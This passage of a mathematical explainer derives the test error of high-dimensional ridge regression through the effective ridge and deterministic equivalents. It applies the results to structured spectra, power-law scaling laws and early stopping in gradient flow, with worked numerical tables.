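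For W, the two averages are related by d = cm, so m = d/c. Putting this into c = 1/(1 + γm) gives c = c/(c + γd), hence c + γd = 1 and

S_W(d) = 1/(1 − γd)

### The effective ridge

Now apply the product rule to Σ̂ = Σ^½WΣ^½. At penalty λ, let the degrees of freedom of Σ̂ be d. Its common eigenvalue is λd/(1 − d). Let κ be the penalty at which the population covariance Σ has the same degrees of freedom, df1(κ) = d. The common eigenvalue of Σ at that point is κd/(1 − d), and that of W is 1 − γd. The product rule becomes

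λd/(1 − d) = (1 − γd) · κd/(1 − d)

and therefore

κ = λ/(1 − γ df1(κ))

This is the central equation of the subject, and κ is the effective ridge. With limited data, Σ̂ acts like Σ scaled down by the factor 1 − γd, so penalising Σ̂ by λ has the same effect as penalising Σ by the larger amount κ. The equation has one positive solution for each λ > 0 because κ(1 − γ df1(κ)) increases with κ wherever it is positive. The solution can be found by bisection.

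*High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (Bach, 2023) shows that κ always lies between λ and λ + Tr(Σ)/n, and approaches the upper end when λ is large. With fewer features than samples, κ goes to zero as λ does, and κ/λ tends to 1/(1 − γ). With more features than samples, κ tends to a positive number as λ goes to zero. This limit solves γ df1(κ) = 1, which means that the sum of η/(η + κ) over the eigenvalues η of Σ equals the number of samples. The minimum-norm interpolator behaves as if it had a penalty of this size, although it has no explicit penalty.

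The training inputs are enough to estimate κ without knowing Σ, because the average of 1/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues s of the n by n matrix XXᵀ/n converges to 1/κ.

### Replacing the resolvent by a fixed matrix

The test error also contains quadratic forms in β, which the spectrum of Σ̂ doesn't determine. For these the theory needs a statement about the whole resolvent Q = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹:

(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ ≃ (κ/λ)(Σ + κI)⁻¹

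The right-hand side is a deterministic equivalent, meaning that it agrees with the left-hand side inside traces, although the total difference between their entries is not small. Atanasov and colleagues define ≃ to mean that (1/p)Tr(AM) and (1/p)Tr(BM) have the same limit for every fixed matrix M with bounded eigenvalues. Strictly, this is too weak for the bias, because dividing by p makes a single quadratic form βᵀQβ vanish in the limit. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) uses a stronger definition, without the division, for test matrices whose squared entries have a bounded sum, which include ββᵀ.

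Removing one sample, as in the isotropic case, yields the equivalent in a few lines. By the definition of Q,

I − λQ = Σ̂Q = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀQ

With Qᵢ and tᵢ = xᵢᵀQᵢxᵢ/n as before, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives xᵢᵀQ = xᵢᵀQᵢ/(1 + tᵢ). Every tᵢ is close to τ = Tr(ΣQ)/n. Since xᵢ is independent of Qᵢ, the product xᵢxᵢᵀ averages to Σ, and removing one sample barely changes Q. So

I − λQ ≃ ΣQ/(1 + τ)

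Solving for Q gives Q = (λI + Σ/(1 + τ))⁻¹ = (κ/λ)(Σ + κI)⁻¹, where κ = λ(1 + τ). Substituting this into the definition of τ gives τ = (κ/λ)γ df1(κ), so κ = λ + κγ df1(κ), which is the central equation again. In the isotropic case, τ = γm.

Atanasov and colleagues use free probability to show that the deterministic equivalent holds for Σ^½MΣ^½ with any noise matrix M that is freely independent of Σ. The effective ridge is then λ times the S-transform of M, and the signal term below uses this formula.

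### The noise term

The excess test error is R = B + V, with V = (σ²/n)Tr[ΣQΣ̂Q] and B = λ²βᵀQΣQβ. Both terms contain Q twice. Replacing each copy of Q separately by its deterministic equivalent gives a wrong answer, because the two copies depend on the same training inputs. Atanasov and colleagues instead write each term as the derivative of an expression containing only one Q. Differentiating the limits is valid because the traces are smooth functions of λ and converge together with their derivatives.

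For the noise, QΣ̂Q = Q − λQ², and this is the derivative of λQ with respect to λ. Hence

V = (σ²/n) · d/dλ Tr[λΣQ]

The equivalent replaces λ Tr(ΣQ) with κ Tr[Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹], which equals pκ df1(κ). The derivative of κη/(η + κ) with respect to κ is η²/(η + κ)², so the derivative of κ df1(κ) is df2(κ). The chain rule then gives V = σ²γ df2(κ)·dκ/dλ.

For the last factor, write the central equation as λ = κ − γκ df1(κ) and differentiate: dλ/dκ = 1 − γ df2(κ). With the abbreviation v = γ df2(κ),

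V = σ²v/(1 − v)

Since df2 is never larger than df1, v is at most γ df1(κ) = 1 − λ/κ, which is below 1 for any positive penalty.

### The signal term and the small shift by Σ

In the bias the matrix between the two resolvents is Σ, so the derivative has to be with respect to something that multiplies Σ. Add a small multiple J of Σ inside the inverse:

Q_J = (Σ̂ + JΣ + λI)⁻¹

The derivative of Q_J with respect to J is −Q_JΣQ_J, so the bias is

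B = −λ² · d/dJ (βᵀQ_Jβ) at J = 0

The shifted matrix is still a product of the familiar kind, because Σ̂ + JΣ = Σ^½(W + JI)Σ^½. The noise matrix W + JI has the same eigenvectors as W and so is also free of Σ. Adding J to every eigenvalue adds J to the R-transform, and the common eigenvalue c now satisfies

c = J + 1/(1 + γm) = J + c/(c + γd)

using m = d/c as before. At J = 0 this gives c = 1 − γd. Rearranged, it reads c(c + γd − 1) = J(c + γd), and to first order in J the solution is

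c = 1 − γd + J/(1 − γd)

The effective ridge κ_J of the shifted problem satisfies κ_J·c = λ, with d = df1(κ_J). In the term with J, it is enough to use the values at J = 0, where 1/(1 − γd) = κ/λ. The equation becomes

κ_J(1 − γ df1(κ_J)) + Jκ²/λ = λ

Differentiating at J = 0 gives (1 − v)κ′ + κ²/λ = 0, so κ′ = −κ²/(λ(1 − v)). Adding a small multiple of Σ lowers the effective ridge, most strongly when v is near 1.

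Let βₖ be the component of β along the k-th eigenvector of Σ, with eigenvalue ηₖ. The equivalent gives

βᵀQ_Jβ → (1/λ) Σₖ κ_J βₖ²/(ηₖ + κ_J)

The derivative of κ/(η + κ) with respect to κ is η/(η + κ)². Multiplying by −λ²·κ′/λ produces the bias, and the whole excess test error is

R = [κ²/(1 − v)] Σₖ ηₖβₖ²/(κ + ηₖ)² + σ²v/(1 − v)

Bach reaches the same formula with a separate equivalent for a product of two resolvents.

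### Reading the formula

If the sample covariance were exactly Σ and the penalty were κ, ridge regression would have a bias of κ² Σₖ ηₖβₖ²/(κ + ηₖ)² and a variance of σ²v, the textbook expressions for fixed inputs. The true error is their sum divided by 1 − v. Bach therefore separates two effects of random inputs, which raise the penalty to κ and multiply the error by 1/(1 − v), a factor that becomes large as v approaches 1.

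The inflation has a simple explanation. Let b be the textbook bias and T = R + σ² the total test error. The formula rearranges to

T = b + σ² + vT

so it is as if every training label carried noise of variance T instead of σ². The part of the target that the model fails to fit acts as extra noise on the labels, and the fit passes a fraction v of that noise on to new predictions.

The effect of each eigenvalue η of Σ depends on its size relative to κ. The model learns directions with η much larger than κ, so they contribute almost nothing to b, while a direction with η much smaller than κ contributes nearly all of its signal variance ηβ².

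The formula is simpler when β has no preferred direction, as in Dobriban and Wager's random-effects model. The optimal penalty is again λ = σ²γ/r², and it gives a total test error of σ²κ/λ.

### Checking the isotropic case

If Σ = I, then df1 = 1/(1 + κ) and df2 = 1/(1 + κ)². The central equation becomes a quadratic with positive root

κ = ½[λ + γ − 1 + √((λ + γ − 1)² + 4λ)]

As λ goes to zero, κ tends to 0 below the threshold and to γ − 1 above it. Below the threshold, v = γ and the bias vanishes, so R = σ²γ/(1 − γ). Above the threshold, v = 1/γ, so 1/(1 − v) = γ/(γ − 1). The bias is r²(γ − 1)²/γ² times this factor, which equals r²(1 − 1/γ), and the noise term is σ²/(γ − 1). These limits match the curves from the Marchenko–Pastur derivation.

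The formula also matches the isotropic table for ridge regression. With r² = 5, σ² = 1, γ = 1 and the best penalty λ = 0.2, κ is 0.558 and v is 0.412, which gives an excess error of 1.79. Adding the noise variance σ² gives a total error of 2.79, which equals σ²κ/λ.

Checking the case Σ = I can catch errors in formulas copied from the literature. Hastie and colleagues write their result for the minimum-norm interpolator with a constant c₀, where c₀γ = 1/κ. One circulating version of the general variance formula is missing a factor of c₀. For Σ = I, it gives a variance of σ²γ, which grows with the number of features, instead of σ²/(γ − 1).

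### A worked example with two eigenvalues

Take two features per sample (γ = 2) and no ridge. Half of the eigenvalues of Σ are 1.6 and half are 0.4, so the average variance per feature is still 1. The effective ridge solves df1(κ) = 1/2:

1.6/(1.6 + κ) + 0.4/(0.4 + κ) = 1

Clearing the fractions gives κ² = 1.6 × 0.4, so κ = 0.8. The ratio η/(η + κ) is 2/3 for the strong directions and 1/3 for the weak ones. So df2 = ½(4/9 + 1/9) = 5/18, v = 5/9 and 1/(1 − v) = 9/4.

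The noise term is 5/9 × 9/4 = 1.25 in units of σ², compared with 1 for isotropic features. For an interpolator, uneven eigenvalues can only raise this term, because df1 is fixed at 1/γ and df2, an average of squares, is at least df1², with equality only when all the eigenvalues are equal.

The fit misses a fraction κ²/[(1 − v)(κ + η)²] of the signal variance. This is 1/9 × 9/4, or 25%, for a strong direction and 4/9 × 9/4, or 100%, for a weak one. The table uses σ² = 1 and a signal variance βᵀΣβ of 5, so predicting zero has an excess error of 5 in every row.

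| Features and target | Signal variance missed | Noise term | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| β in the strong directions | 25% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| β spread evenly | 40% | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| β in the weak directions | 100% | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Isotropic features | 50% | 1 | 3.5 |

The model partly learns the weak directions. Averaged over training sets, the fitted weight there is η/(η + κ), or one third, of the true weight. The missing two thirds adds an error of 4/9 of the signal variance. The other 5/9 comes from errors in other directions, because in a small sample the weak features correlate by chance with features unrelated to the label. At η = 0.4, these errors exactly cancel the gain from partly learning the weak directions.

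### Other routes to the same equations

The rules for free matrices are theorems, but Atanasov and colleagues derive the matrix version non-rigorously, using diagrams and keeping only the leading terms at large p. They also assume Gaussian data. Bach's proof is rigorous and covers any z with independent entries whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, provided that the eigenvalues of Σ stay between fixed positive bounds.

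Physicists first derived many of these formulas with the replica method from statistical physics. The method assigns each weight vector a probability that falls with its training loss, and it requires the average of log Z over data sets, where Z is the normalising constant. This average is hard to compute directly, so physicists compute the average of Zᵏ for positive integers k, which amounts to studying k copies of the model on the same data, and then extend the answer to k = 0. Neither this extension nor the usual assumption that the copies are interchangeable has a general justification, so the method is not rigorous, although its answer for ridge regression agrees with the theorems.

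The Gaussian min-max theorem is rigorous and builds on a comparison inequality that Yehoram Gordon proved in the 1980s. To apply it, one first rewrites ridge regression as a minimum over weights and a maximum over residuals, in which the Gaussian matrix Z appears only in a term that multiplies it by both. The theorem then replaces the matrix with two Gaussian vectors, which gives a much simpler problem with the same limiting solution. This leaves a few scalar equations, which reduce to those for κ and v. The proof requires Gaussian data and a convex loss, but it doesn't need a formula for the fitted weights, so it also handles absolute error or logistic loss, for which there is no resolvent.

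Approximate message passing is an iterative algorithm for computing the fit. After each step, its estimate behaves like the true weights plus Gaussian noise, and a one-line recursion gives the variance of that noise. At the fixed point for ridge regression, the variance is σ² + R, which is T in the identity above. Mohsen Bayati and Andrea Montanari proved the recursion for Gaussian matrices, so this approach is also rigorous. Like the min-max theorem, it extends to other convex losses, but each loss requires a proof that the algorithm converges to the minimiser.

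Methods based on the resolvent require a squared loss, but they allow non-Gaussian entries in z and give the most precise error estimates. Dobriban and Wager assumed a random β and bounded twelfth moments for the entries of z. Hastie and colleagues allow any fixed β and need slightly more than four moments for the limit. They also bound the error at finite size when all moments are bounded. For ridge regression, this bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, with a constant that grows as λ shrinks. For the minimum-norm interpolator, they prove only a rate of n^(−1/7) but expect the true rate to be 1/√n. In simulations by Dobriban and Wager, the limiting formula was already accurate with 20 training samples.

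*Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices* (2026) extends the approach to obtain the limiting error of estimators other than ridge regression. Ridge applies the function 1/(s + λ) to each eigenvalue s of the sample covariance, and these estimators apply other continuous functions.

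## What shapes can the curve take when data and target have structure?

In the two-eigenvalue example, moving β from the strong directions to the weak ones raised the excess test error from 2.5 to 6.25, with everything else unchanged. The general formula shows where such differences come from:

R = [κ²/(1 − v)] Σₖ ηₖβₖ²/(κ + ηₖ)² + σ²v/(1 − v)

The effective ridge κ determines how much of the target the fit recovers, and the factor 1/(1 − v) multiplies the error from the unrecovered part and the noise.

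### The effective ridge as a soft cut-off

Along a direction with eigenvalue η, the fitted weight is on average a fraction f = η/(η + κ) of the true weight. This fraction is 91% when η is ten times κ and 9% when η is a tenth of κ, so κ acts as a gradual cut-off, spread over roughly a factor of ten on each side.

With more features than samples and no penalty, the fractions f add up to n, so the model learns the equivalent of n full directions, and it learns the strongest directions most fully. More data lower κ, so the model learns more of the weaker directions.

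The same fractions determine v, which is Σf²/n, or Σf²/Σf when there is no penalty. If every f is close to 0 or 1, squaring barely changes it, so v is close to 1 and the error is large. If many directions are half learned, v is well below 1. A peak should therefore appear whenever the cut-off falls in a gap in the spectrum, with some directions far above it and the rest far below.

### Several peaks without label noise

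Atanasov and colleagues plot an example with 10 eigenvalues of 1, 100 of 0.01 and 10,000 of 0.00001. The labels contain no noise, and the target puts more weight on the groups with smaller eigenvalues. The table shows the formula's values for this spectrum with no penalty and with true weights of 1, 10 and 100 in the three groups, so the group with the smallest eigenvalues holds 90% of the signal variance. Predicting zero would give an error of 1.

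| Samples | Excess test error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.54 |
| 12 | 2.12 |
| 37 | 1.62 |
| 115 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 |
| 5,000 | 0.47 |

The error peaks when the number of samples n is near 10 and again near 110, where there are just enough samples to cover the first group and then the first two groups. With fewer than about 700 samples, the fit is worse than predicting zero, even though the labels contain no noise.

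The weakest group causes this, because the part of the target that the fit misses acts as extra label noise. With a hundred samples, the fit cannot tell 10,000 faint directions apart, but they still contribute to every label, and the stronger directions cannot explain how that contribution varies from sample to sample. There is no third peak at n = p, because by then no unlearned directions remain to add noise.

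The weak directions also limit the height of the peaks. Suppose the samples are just covering a group with eigenvalue η. The much smaller eigenvalues below it add their sum divided by n to the penalty. Let t be this extra penalty divided by η. Atanasov and colleagues locate the maximum of v for a fixed t, and substituting it back gives

largest v = 1/(√t + √(1 + t))²

At the second peak in the table, t is about 0.09 and the inflation factor 1/(1 − v) is a little above 2. If t were 0.001, the factor would be 16. So without label noise, a tall peak needs a tail that has very little variance but still affects the target.

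The error curve can have any number of peaks if the covariance has enough groups of eigenvalues. *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model* (2022) shows this for noiseless regression with a randomly drawn β, by placing the groups at widely separated scales. *Multiple Descent* (2020) does something similar with n fixed, adding features one at a time and choosing the distribution of each so that the error rises or falls as desired. These peaks come from the structure of the data. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) calls them linear peaks and distinguishes them from a further peak that nonlinear features produce whatever the input covariance.

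How much of this appears in practice depends on whether real spectra have gaps. In kernel regression, gaps appear when the inputs have many coordinates and no preferred direction. The eigenvalues then fall into groups, roughly one for each polynomial degree, and with d coordinates the peaks are near n = d, d² and so on. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) instead analyses high-dimensional inputs whose covariance eigenvalues decay as a power law. As the decay gets steeper, the peaks flatten towards zero, the valleys between them fill in, and the interpolation peak moves to smaller sample sizes.

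Tuning the ridge penalty removes the peaks too. Wu and Xu (2020) prove in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* that, for any Σ that meets their conditions, the error falls steadily as n grows if λ is optimal and β is spread evenly over the directions. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) also finds that the error does not rise with more samples when the penalty is optimally tuned.

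### When the target lies in the strong directions

The simplest structured covariance is the spiked one, which is the identity plus extra variance in one direction. If β points along the spike, the problem is much easier than in the isotropic case, because the target depends only on the direction that is fitted first.

Hastie and colleagues study a version with several spikes, which they motivate by hidden variables. Each sample has d latent variables z, independent and of variance one, and the label is θᵀz + ξ, where ξ is noise. The model never sees z. It sees p features, each a weighted sum of the latent variables plus its own independent noise of variance one:

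x = Wz + u

Here W is a p by d matrix whose columns are perpendicular and equally long, with WᵀW = (p/d)I. For Gaussian variables this is ordinary linear regression in disguise. The covariance is Σ = I + WWᵀ, with d eigenvalues of 1 + p/d and the rest equal to 1, and β lies entirely in the d strong directions. The noise variance is

σ² = var(ξ) + ‖θ‖²·d/(p + d)

The second term is the part of the label that the features cannot reveal, and it shrinks as p grows.

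The table uses d = 20, n = 400, ‖θ‖ = 1 and no noise ξ, so the labels have variance 1. It gives the total test error because σ² changes with p.

| Features p | γ = p/n | Total test error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 440 | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| 800 | 2 | 0.051 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 0.0081 |
| no limit | no limit | 0.0026 |

Past the threshold, the error keeps falling as features are added, so the largest model is the best. Each new feature is another noisy measurement of the same 20 quantities, and the noise averages out, whereas in the isotropic model a fixed signal was split among more features. Hastie and colleagues find that their formula closely matches simulations at d = 20, averaged over 100 data sets. They note that people see the same behaviour in large neural networks. That resemblance depends on the target, because the same covariance with β in the weak directions would give a poor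 interpolator.

### When the best penalty is zero or negative

The last row of the table raises a question. With unlimited features the latent variables are in effect visible, and least squares on 20 noiseless variables with 400 samples would have no error at all. The interpolator still has an error of 0.0026 because the feature noise u acts as a penalty. When p is much larger than n, the noise vectors of different samples are nearly perpendicular and equally long, so UUᵀ/n is close to (p/n)I, where the rows of U are the noise vectors. Collecting the latent vectors in the rows of Z,

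XXᵀ/n ≈ (p/d)·[ZZᵀ/n + (d/n)I]

The bracket is what ridge regression on z would use with a penalty of d/n, here 0.05. An explicit penalty λ on the features adds λd/p to this. The best penalty for isotropic variables, from the earlier rule, is (d/n)·var(ξ)/‖θ‖². Setting the total equal to the best value gives

best λ ≈ −(p/n)·(1 − var(ξ)/‖θ‖²)

The best explicit penalty is negative whenever the label noise is weaker than the latent signal and p is far larger than n. Hastie and colleagues consider only positive penalties and find that the best one in that range tends to zero, even with some label noise.

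Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, found the same effect in data. They predicted ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a positive penalty clearly did best in cross-validation. With all the genes, the smallest penalty tried gave the best predictions for five of the ten measurements, and for four others the interpolator did nearly as well as the best penalty.

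They also proved that columns of pure noise regularise the fit. Adding q columns of random numbers, each with variance nλ/q, to X adds a matrix to XXᵀ that converges to nλI as q grows. The predictions of the minimum-norm interpolator therefore converge to those of ridge regression with penalty λ on the original features. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the best explicit penalty as the shrinkage the problem needs minus the shrinkage the noise features already supply.

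In a simulation, Kobak and colleagues gave all features a common correlated component, pointed β along the resulting spike and set the signal variance to ten times the noise variance. With 64 samples, the best penalty became negative at about 600 features and was about −2.3 at 1,000 features. A negative penalty λ is risky because the fit diverges when −λ reaches the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n. On images of handwritten digits with 2,000 random features and 64 samples, the best penalty was about −1.25, based on an average that excludes the 20 of 100 training sets whose smallest eigenvalue was too close to −λ.

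Wu and Xu give the general condition for the sign when p exceeds n. If there is no label noise and the squared weights βₖ² tend to increase with the eigenvalue ηₖ, the best penalty is negative. If they decrease with ηₖ, it is positive even though there is no noise to suppress. The two-eigenvalue example, with γ = 2, eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4 and σ² = 0, shows both cases:

| Position of β | Best λ | Signal variance missed at λ = 0 | Missed at the best λ |
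|---|---|---|---|
| Strong directions | −0.07 | 25% | 23.9% |
| Spread evenly | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Weak directions | 0.92 | 100% | 90% |

The gain from a negative penalty is small here, and it disappears once the noise variance exceeds 1/27 of the signal variance. Noise always pushes the optimal penalty up, so the optimum can be negative only with a strong signal, many weak directions, or both.

When β is spread evenly over the eigendirections, the best penalty cannot be negative. The limiting error depends on β only through its squared components βₖ², so a fixed β with equal components has the same error as one drawn from a Gaussian with variance r²/p in every direction. For that random β, the Bayesian argument from the isotropic case again gives λ = σ²γ/r² as the best penalty, which is never negative. Minimum-norm interpolation in effect assumes equally large weights in all directions. If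 the strong directions hold more than an equal share of β, κ is too high for them, and a negative λ lowers it.

The optimal penalty is also never negative when there are fewer features than samples, because at λ = 0 there is no bias left to remove. By a similar argument, it is never negative when the test inputs are the training inputs with fresh noise. For that setting, *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) gives the optimal penalty as the noise variance times a positive factor that depends on how β aligns with the data. A negative optimal penalty therefore requires new test inputs that extend into directions the training set did not cover.

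### Power laws

Many real data sets have eigenvalues that fall smoothly over many scales. The standard model is

ηₖ = k^(−α) and ηₖβₖ² = k^(−1−δ)

with α above 1 and an unlimited number of features. The first exponent describes the inputs. The second describes the target: the signal variance beyond direction k falls like k^(−δ), so a large δ means a target concentrated in the strong directions. (The literature often writes δ as 2α times a "source" exponent.)

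Start with no penalty. The fractions f are 1/(1 + κk^α), and for small κ their sum is close to an integral:

Σf ≈ C·κ^(−1/α), where C = (π/α)/sin(π/α)

Setting this equal to n gives κ = (C/n)^α, so the cut-off falls as a power of n. The sum of squares is (1 − 1/α) times the same expression, so v = 1 − 1/α and the inflation factor 1/(1 − v) is α for every n. A steady power law produces no peaks because the share of half-learned directions stays the same as κ moves down the spectrum.

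The signal term has two parts. Directions beyond k = n are mostly unlearned and contribute about n^(−δ). The strongest directions contribute about κ², or n^(−2α), because even a small shrinkage leaves some error. The slower of the two dominates:

R ∝ n^(−ω), where ω is the smaller of δ and 2α

With label noise, the interpolator's error also contains the term σ²v/(1 − v) = σ²(α − 1), which does not depend on n, so the curve falls like n^(−ω) at first and then flattens.

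A penalty avoids the plateau. If λ is well above (C/n)^α, then κ is close to λ, the signal term is about λ^(ω/α), and the noise term is about σ²λ^(−1/α)/n. A smaller λ lowers the first and raises the second. Balancing them gives λ ∝ (σ²/n)^(α/(1+ω)) and

R ∝ (σ²/n)^(ω/(1+ω))

For example, if α = 2 and every βₖ = 1, then δ = ω = 1 and the total signal variance is 1.64. The exponent is then 1 without noise, and 1/2 with noise when the penalty is chosen optimally.

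| Samples | No noise, no penalty | σ² = 0.01, no penalty | σ² = 0.01, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.00025 | 0.010 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000025 | 0.010 | 0.00016 |

Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) derived these regimes in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* and showed that noise explains why classical theory gave the exponent ω/(1 + ω) while newer work reported the faster ω. Others had suggested that the first exponent described the worst case and the second the typical case. In fact, the same learning curve can show both, first ω and then ω/(1 + ω), with the change starting where n^(−ω) is about σ². If the noise is very small, the slower rate appears only at sample sizes too large to reach in practice. Cui and colleagues observed the crossover in simulations with Gaussian features and in kernel regression on real data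 sets.

The derivation has two limitations. Bach points out that power-law eigenvalues are unbounded when rescaled to fit the proportional limit, which violates the theorem's assumptions, although the formulas matched the simulations. The second limitation is that if α is 1 or less, the eigenvalues have no finite sum and κ depends on the number of features p. According to Atanasov and colleagues, v then rises towards 1 as n approaches p, which brings back the peak at the interpolation threshold.

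### What this says about empirical scaling laws

The loss of large language models also falls as a power of the amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues fitted such laws in 2020 and found exponents below 0.1 for both data and model size, as Atanasov and colleagues recount. Hoffmann and colleagues later added a constant for the unpredictability of text, which corresponds to σ² in the total test error.

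Linear theory gives one way such laws can arise, since power laws in the inputs and the target produce a power law in the error. A small exponent means that the target has a long tail of weak directions. With ω = 0.1, halving the excess error takes about a thousand times as much data.

However, the theory only converts α and δ into ω, so someone has to measure α and δ before it can predict the exponent. A measured exponent doesn't identify α and δ, because an error that falls like n^(−0.1) could come from a noiseless problem with ω = 0.1 or from a noisy, well-tuned one with ω = 1/9.

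The derivation also assumes squared error, independent samples and features that stay fixed during training, while language models train on cross-entropy and learn their features. It doesn't include a separate limit on model size, and adding one requires a random layer before the trained weights. It describes only the finished fit and leaves out the computation needed to reach it.

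## How does the error change during training?

Gradient descent from zero eventually reaches the minimum-norm solution. It first fits the directions in which the training inputs vary most, and is much slower to fit the directions with small eigenvalues, which cause the peak in test error at the interpolation threshold. The test error can therefore be far lower partway through training than at the end.

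### One speed for each eigenvalue

If the steps are so small that the weights move continuously, gradient descent becomes gradient flow. On half the training error, it obeys

db/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xb)/n = Σ̂(β̂ − b)

where β̂ is the minimum-norm solution. Along an eigenvector of Σ̂ with eigenvalue s, the distance to β̂ shrinks at rate s. Starting from zero, the weight in that direction at time t is the fraction 1 − e^(−st) of its final value. Directions with s well above 1/t are almost finished, and those with s well below 1/t have hardly started. In ordinary gradient descent with a small step size ε, k steps correspond to t = kε.

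The final weight in each direction is the true weight plus noise of variance σ²/(ns). For isotropic features, every direction holds an equal share of r² on average, so summing the squared errors gives

R(t) = average over s of [r²e^(−2st) + (σ²γ/s)(1 − e^(−st))²]

The average is over the Marchenko–Pastur law, and the second term is taken to be zero at s = 0. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, prove this limit for a β with a random direction. For Gaussian features, the limit also holds for a fixed β, by the same rotation argument that gave the interpolator's bias.

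As t goes to infinity, the first term vanishes except at the zero eigenvalues, and the second becomes σ²γ times the average of 1/s over the nonzero ones. Their sum is the isotropic curve of the fully trained model.

### Why the error falls and then rises

Suppose the fit has learned a fraction g of the final weight in a direction with eigenvalue s. That direction contributes r²(1 − g)² + σ²γg²/s, which is smallest at

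g = s/(s + λ*), with λ* = σ²γ/r²

Ridge regression with the best penalty λ* fits a fraction s/(s + λ*) of the least-squares solution along a direction with eigenvalue s. Gradient flow from zero reaches this fraction at time ln(1 + s/λ*)/s. Before then, more training improves the estimate along that direction, and afterwards it mostly adds noise.

Directions with larger eigenvalues pass their best points sooner, and no direction passes its best point later than t = 1/λ*. The test error therefore falls until the direction with the largest eigenvalue passes its best point, and after t = 1/λ* it can only rise. The best stopping time lies between these two times, so it is finite whenever there is label noise. Without noise, λ* is zero and the error never rises.

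The table uses r² = 5 and σ² = 1, as in the isotropic examples.

| Training time t | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 2.19 | 2.47 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.84 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 2.25 | 2.78 |
| 100 | 5.28 | 6.32 | 4.76 |
| no limit | 9 | infinite | 5 |
| Best ridge | 1.59 | 1.79 | 2.24 |

At t = 10 the error rises steadily with γ across the table, but at t = 100 it peaks around γ = 1. Double descent in the number of features therefore appears only after long training. At γ = 1 the error eventually grows like 0.66σ²√t, because there are always smaller eigenvalues left to fit. At γ = 1.25 the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is 0.014, and the fit is nearly finished by t = 100. At γ = 0.9 the smallest eigenvalue is 0.0026, and at t = 100 the error is still well below its final value of 9.

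### Early stopping compared with ridge

Ridge regression learns the fraction s/(s + λ) of each direction, and gradient flow learns 1 − e^(−st). With λ = 1/t, the two fractions nearly agree when s is very large or very small. Gradient flow always learns more, but at most 1.3 times as much. Since the variance depends on the square of this fraction, Ali and colleagues show that the squared error of the weights under gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. This bound holds for any feature matrix, any β and every t. For the error on new inputs, they prove the same bound only on average over the direction of β.

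When both methods use their best setting, the error of gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge, again averaged over the direction of β. Early stopping cannot beat ridge in this setting because a single penalty λ* is best for every direction, while each direction has a different best stopping time. The difference is usually small. In the table, stopping at t = 3 gives an error about 3% higher than the best ridge penalty does, and in a simulation by Ali and colleagues with 500 samples and 1,000 features, the lowest errors of the two methods differed by 0.4%.

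The benefit of early stopping also depends on the penalty λ. With the penalty, each direction ends training at the fraction s/(s + λ) instead of 1. If λ is at least λ*, no direction goes past its best point, so stopping early cannot help. Lolas proves this and finds that early stopping helps most when λ is far below λ*.

Choosing the stopping time from the training data is harder than choosing λ. For ridge, a leverage formula known as generalised cross-validation estimates the test error from the training error. *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (2024) proves that this estimate does not converge to the true error for early-stopped gradient descent.

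### Peaks in training time

Neural networks sometimes show a second descent over training time, in which the test error falls, rises and then falls again. The isotropic model started from zero cannot show a second descent, because the error in every direction only increases after t = 1/λ*. A second descent requires directions that are slow to learn but important for the target.

Suppose n/2 features have variance 1 and another n/10 have a tiny variance, so the fit learns the second group far more slowly. Each group contributes 1 to the variance of the labels, and σ² is 0.1. The excess test error starts at 2. While the fit learns the fast group, the slow group acts as extra label noise of variance 1. The error dips to about 1.4 and then climbs to 2.1 as the fast weights fit this noise. Much later the fit learns the slow group too, which removes the extra noise, and the error falls to 0.15.

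*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) attributes the second descent in a linear model to such informative directions with small eigenvalues. In its test on a deep network, removing the small-eigenvalue components of the training images eliminated the second descent but made the final test error worse, as one would expect if those components were informative. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) also attributes the peak to differences in learning speed, and finds no counterpart to the interpolation threshold in training time.

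Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, solve gradient flow for a random-feature model with one frozen nonlinear layer, Gaussian inputs, and a linear target with Gaussian noise. The test error at time t combines single and double integrals over spectral densities, which solve a closed system of algebraic equations. The double integral arises because the test error has a term quadratic in the weights, and each factor of the weights has its own exponential in t. The derivation assumes, without proof, that the relevant random quantities concentrate around their averages and that the nonlinear features behave like Gaussian ones. Simulations with 5,000 input dimensions match the infinite-time formula.

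Their curves show that the peak where the number of samples equals the number of trained weights also forms late. Near this threshold, the test error reaches a minimum just before the peak forms, roughly between t = 1 and t = 10. A separate peak, where the number of samples equals the number of input dimensions, seems to form earlier. With many more trained weights than samples, the test error falls in two steps at very different times, although the training error has only one time scale.

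Bodin and Macris also find a true second descent in time when there are twice as many weights as samples, the penalty is small, and the label noise and random starting weights are sizeable. The error curve has a long bump on a logarithmic time axis, so the second descent comes far later than the first. They compare this bump to the one that earlier experiments found in deep networks.

### What stochastic gradient descent adds

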